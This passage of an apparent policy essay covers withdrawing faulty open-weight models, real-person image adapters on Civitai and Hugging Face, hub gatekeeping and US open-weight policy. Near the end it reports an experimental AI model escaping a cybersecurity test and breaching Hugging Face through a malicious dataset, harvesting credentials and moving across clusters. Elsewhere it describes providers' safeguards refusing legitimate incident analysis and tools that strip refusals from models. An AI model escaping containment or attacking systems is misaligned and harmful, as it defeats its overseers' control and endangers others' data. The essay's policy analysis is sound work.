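This gives the fine-tune's changes on top of the corrected base. The same calculation works for a merge of two Qwen fine-tunes whose shares add up to 1. But it may not remove the fault, because the fine-tuner's changes could interfere with the correction, as they can in any merge. It also requires the faulty original, which Alibaba has just deleted. A developer that withdraws a model should therefore keep a copy, clearly marked as faulty, available to people who repair derivatives, or at least publish the difference between the faulty and corrected versions.

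Quantisers have to start again from the corrected weights. Even then, rounding could distort a small correction. If Alibaba changed a weight by 0.002 and the build's levels are 0.05 apart, the weight has about a one in 25 chance of moving to a different level. The few weights that move will change by too much, and the rest won't change at all. Across a whole matrix, this should average out to roughly the right change, but with noise that the corrected original doesn't have. The quantiser would therefore need to test whether the new build still has the fault.

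Many makers won't do any of this. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1.12 million Hugging Face models and found that developers rarely update a model after release and that only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed changes. A maker might still read a warning on a page with no earlier discussion, but someone who published a build two years ago and moved on probably wouldn't. Hugging Face could warn the makers of every model that names Qwen3.8-27B as its base, but it would miss the many that name no base unless someone inferred their descent from the weights.

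Popular intermediaries could spread the correction much faster than Alibaba could alone. If lmstudio-community replaced its build and LM Studio warned everyone who had the old one, a large share of home users would hear about the fault. LM Studio could recognise each faulty build by its checksum.

All this assumes that people want the correction, as they probably would if the fault endangered their own data. If the model instead gave unusually good help with making a pathogen, the most worrying users would be the ones who kept the old file. DeepSeek could move all its API customers to another model in four days whether they liked it or not, but a developer has to persuade people who have downloaded the weights to switch.

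### Adapters that depict real people

Image adapters are one case in which a hub has tried to withdraw thousands of derivatives. A LoRA adapter trained on photographs of one person lets an image model produce new pictures of that person. Many people use such adapters to make sexual images without the subject's consent.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, 80% of them labelled as LoRA adapters, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

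The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of two image-model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluding those with few downloads. They found 2,081 made to depict real people (2,083 in one of the paper's tables), with 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Of the 2,081, 96% depicted women. By December 2024, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their counts describe what people published and downloaded rather than the images they made. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and very few had a more explicit one. But uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages. The site did not clearly prohibit adapters that could make such images, as long as the sample pictures were tame.

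Making a "Celebrity" model took as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes. Even so, a small group of users made a large share of them. One user had uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

Payment companies did more than the study to change Civitai's policy. Under pressure from them, the site had already stopped people earning money from real-person content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site still lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments on 23 May 2025, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

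Civitai's *Policy Update* (22 May 2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, however innocent, and described this as a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". The removal was therefore a condition for finding a new payment company, and it came too late to keep the old one. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* adds that Civitai also cited new American and European laws. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study. In July a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted celebrity and pornographic models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

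Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their files, and some users made copies before the deadline. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they organised on the chat service Discord and shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity found nothing. A separate website matched each model's old name to its new location.

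The reporter found the copies with the help of two Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who had a list of at least 50,000 deleted models and their checksums. More than 5,000 of these models, about a tenth, were on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have used the same list to block exact copies, although an uploader can avoid a match by changing one bit of the file.

When Transformer sent Hugging Face links to some of these models in July 2025 for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some, left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's rules as prohibiting any model of a person who hadn't consented, while 404 Media found no explicit ban on models that merely reproduce someone's likeness.

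### The position in 2026

A person who wants to make a fake nude may no longer need an adapter, because newer image editors can alter a single photograph. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven of the models produced one.

They also set up their own editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of all requests, so removing celebrity adapters would not help most of the people targeted.

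The 73% is probably a poor estimate of how people use Spaces in general. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But a person who gets an error may reword the request and be counted again. People whose requests mainstream services refuse also have fewer other tools to choose from than people with ordinary editing jobs. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked only a sample. Even a much lower share would mean that ordinary editing tools attract a good deal of abuse.

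Governments have started to press Hugging Face directly. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for reporting illegal content. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked the company what it checks before a Space goes public and how many Spaces it has removed. She also asked why it reportedly considers it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

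Hugging Face may be able to do much more even if it is right about that. In August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make such images. Testing an application before it reaches the public takes much less work than inspecting every image that applications make.

Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports the argument that the EU's new ban on apps that digitally undress people will miss tools on a hub. That seems too pessimistic about Spaces, because a Space that takes a photograph and returns an undressed version looks very much like an AI system. The criticism is fairer when the hub offers only a file for download.

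### Should intermediaries be gatekeepers?

Many proposals would have hubs, applications and hosts keep harmful derivatives from the public. The argument is that most users get their models from a few intermediaries and won't go around them, and that these intermediaries can recognise harmful derivatives. If so, a few companies could prevent a lot of harm with modest effort.

Supply is concentrated, and Civitai had nine tenths of the real-person models in the Oxford sample. However, people who want a harmful derivative may not use the same sources as everyone else. For example, a rule for LM Studio's recommended downloads would reach many people, but few of them would be looking for an uncensored model.

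Whether an intermediary can recognise a harmful derivative depends on what kind it is. An adapter named after an actress and an exact copy of a known file are both easy to spot. Civitai's record on sexual images of children suggests that determined enforcement can work. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material.

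"Uncensored" language models are harder to judge because they also have legitimate uses. Stokel-Walker quotes the maker of Heretic, a tool that removes refusals, as arguing that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, is torn about whether hubs should allow the resulting models.

Automatic tests would also make mistakes. Hugging Face gained about 2,500 models a day in early 2026. Suppose 0.6% of them had their refusals removed, which is about the highest share consistent with the 10a Labs count, and a test caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would flag about 38 models a day, and only 13 or 14 of the flags would be correct. The test would be far too inaccurate for automatic deletion, but a few employees could check 38 models a day by hand.

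The claim that most users won't go around a gatekeeper is the least tested. Civitai's users saved thousands of adapters, which shows that some people will work hard to avoid a ban. But these people were uploaders, and there seem to be no figures on how many former downloaders followed the adapters to the new site. To find a copy, they first had to learn that the archive existed.

Defenders of gatekeeping reply that obstacles help even when people can get around them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the modified model to everyone.

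This reply is strong when the harm comes from many casual users. If 1,000 people would each have made a fake nude of someone they know, and a missing tool puts off 900 of them, most of the would-be victims are spared. The reply is much weaker when one capable attacker is enough. A criminal group that wants a model for writing ransomware will probably spend an afternoon removing refusals. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that the ordinary weights are free to download. Removing the uncensored copies would mostly stop people who lack the skill to make their own, and those people may also be less able to use them.

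Gatekeepers can also remove legitimate material. Civitai's ban covered innocent pictures as well as sexual ones, and two of the re-uploaded adapters depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to satirise. A payment company doesn't have to explain its decisions to the artists who lose their work or offer them an appeal. On balance, the evidence supports gatekeeping for derivatives that are easy to identify and have few legitimate uses, such as adapters for undressing people. Keeping general uncensored models out of search results and recommendations would make them almost as hard to get as removing them would, and a hub wouldn't have to decide who may have them.

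### What local copies protect

Gatekeeping has to be weighed against the privacy, continuity and vendor independence that a local copy gives people. Hugging Face itself needed that independence in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine processing it. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

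The security team had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and neither the logs nor the stolen credentials left the company.

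An experimental OpenAI model carried out an attack. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, reports that the model had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. The model's weights were not public, so keeping a model closed evidently doesn't guarantee control over it.

The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from having their own capable model. It doesn't show that hosted models should have no safeguards, a conclusion Hugging Face explicitly rejects. A hosting service might have helped if it could have confirmed who was asking. OpenMined, which is promoting its own system, proposes technology that would let a security team prove where its logs came from, so that the provider could make a narrow exception to its safeguards. That could work for a well-known company with time to arrange it, but the company would still have to send its logs to someone else. Few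 small organisations could run a model as large as GLM-5.2 in an emergency, so a quantised build or a smaller model may be their realistic alternative.

### Dividing the work

In April 2024 the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on who should reduce the risks of open models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists 15 measures to prevent, detect and respond to misuse, and names the parties that should carry out each one.

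Under the framework, developers have a leading role in 12 of the measures, including filtering training data, testing for misuse and publishing guidance. Application makers have a leading role in six, such as filters suited to their product. Hubs and hosting services, which the framework groups together, have a leading role in five, such as moderating models and punishing violations. People who modify models have a leading role in only one, safety measures for a particular use, but a supporting role in several others.

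This division fits reasonably well with what each party can see and do. However, it gives modifiers little responsibility, even though only a fine-tuner can notice before publication that training has weakened a model's refusals. Partnership on AI did expect that modifiers might need closer attention as their part of the industry grew. The framework also gives payment companies no role, although they turned out to have more influence over Civitai than any party it lists.

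Newer proposals are more specific about hubs. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs ban prolific offenders and require evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person. Uploaders would do most of the work under a consent rule, which would be simple to apply to labelled adapters but would miss the archivists' "Test model" files. Automatic testing of the kind AI Forensics built examines behaviour, so a false name wouldn't hide an application from it, but each test takes computing time. The consent rule and automatic testing would work better together. Partnership on AI also considered a review of every model's documents before upload, and warned that it could slow down developers who publish changes often and turn a neutral hub into a publisher.

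In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through an API or to selected partners, watches for problems, and publishes the weights only if it is satisfied. In the Qwen example, Alibaba might have found the security fault this way while it could still correct every copy. Outside developers have to wait longer for the weights, though, and someone could steal or leak them meanwhile. Staged release also can't reveal what fine-tuners will do, because they don't yet have the weights. Developers can partly make up for this by testing harmful fine-tunes of their own, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

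### The American debate over open weights

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. OpenMined traces this policy from a 2024 Commerce Department report, which recommended against restricting open weights but did not rule it out, to the 2025 AI Action Plan, which treated them as a strategic asset. An executive order in June 2026 set up the review of powerful models before release and explicitly ruled out compulsory licences. Reports suggest that the resulting pressure on closed models has led some developers to move towards open weights, because no government can make a provider switch off a model that anyone can download.

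The Trump administration is also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Fortune describes concern in Washington about national security and cheap Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, that rival the leading American ones. Supporters of restrictions can point to the control that developers give up when they publish weights. Opponents fear that the United States would lose influence over a technology that other countries will use anyway. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has backed Nvidia's push for open models and signed a letter with its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both have a commercial interest, since Hugging Face distributes open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

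A US government limit on new American releases could work because it would apply while the developer still had the only copy, but it would not affect models released elsewhere. American hubs, hosting services and large companies would obey a ban on Chinese models because they have too much to lose by ignoring it. The ban would hardly affect a person with the files on a laptop. It would also have denied Hugging Face the Chinese model it used to investigate its own breach.

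Such a ban would be difficult to define because so many of the largest American open models are modified versions of Chinese ones. If it covered only files published by Chinese companies, it would not apply to those models. Extending it to every model descended from those files would require American companies to trace what their models were made from, which many publishers of derivatives have never recorded.
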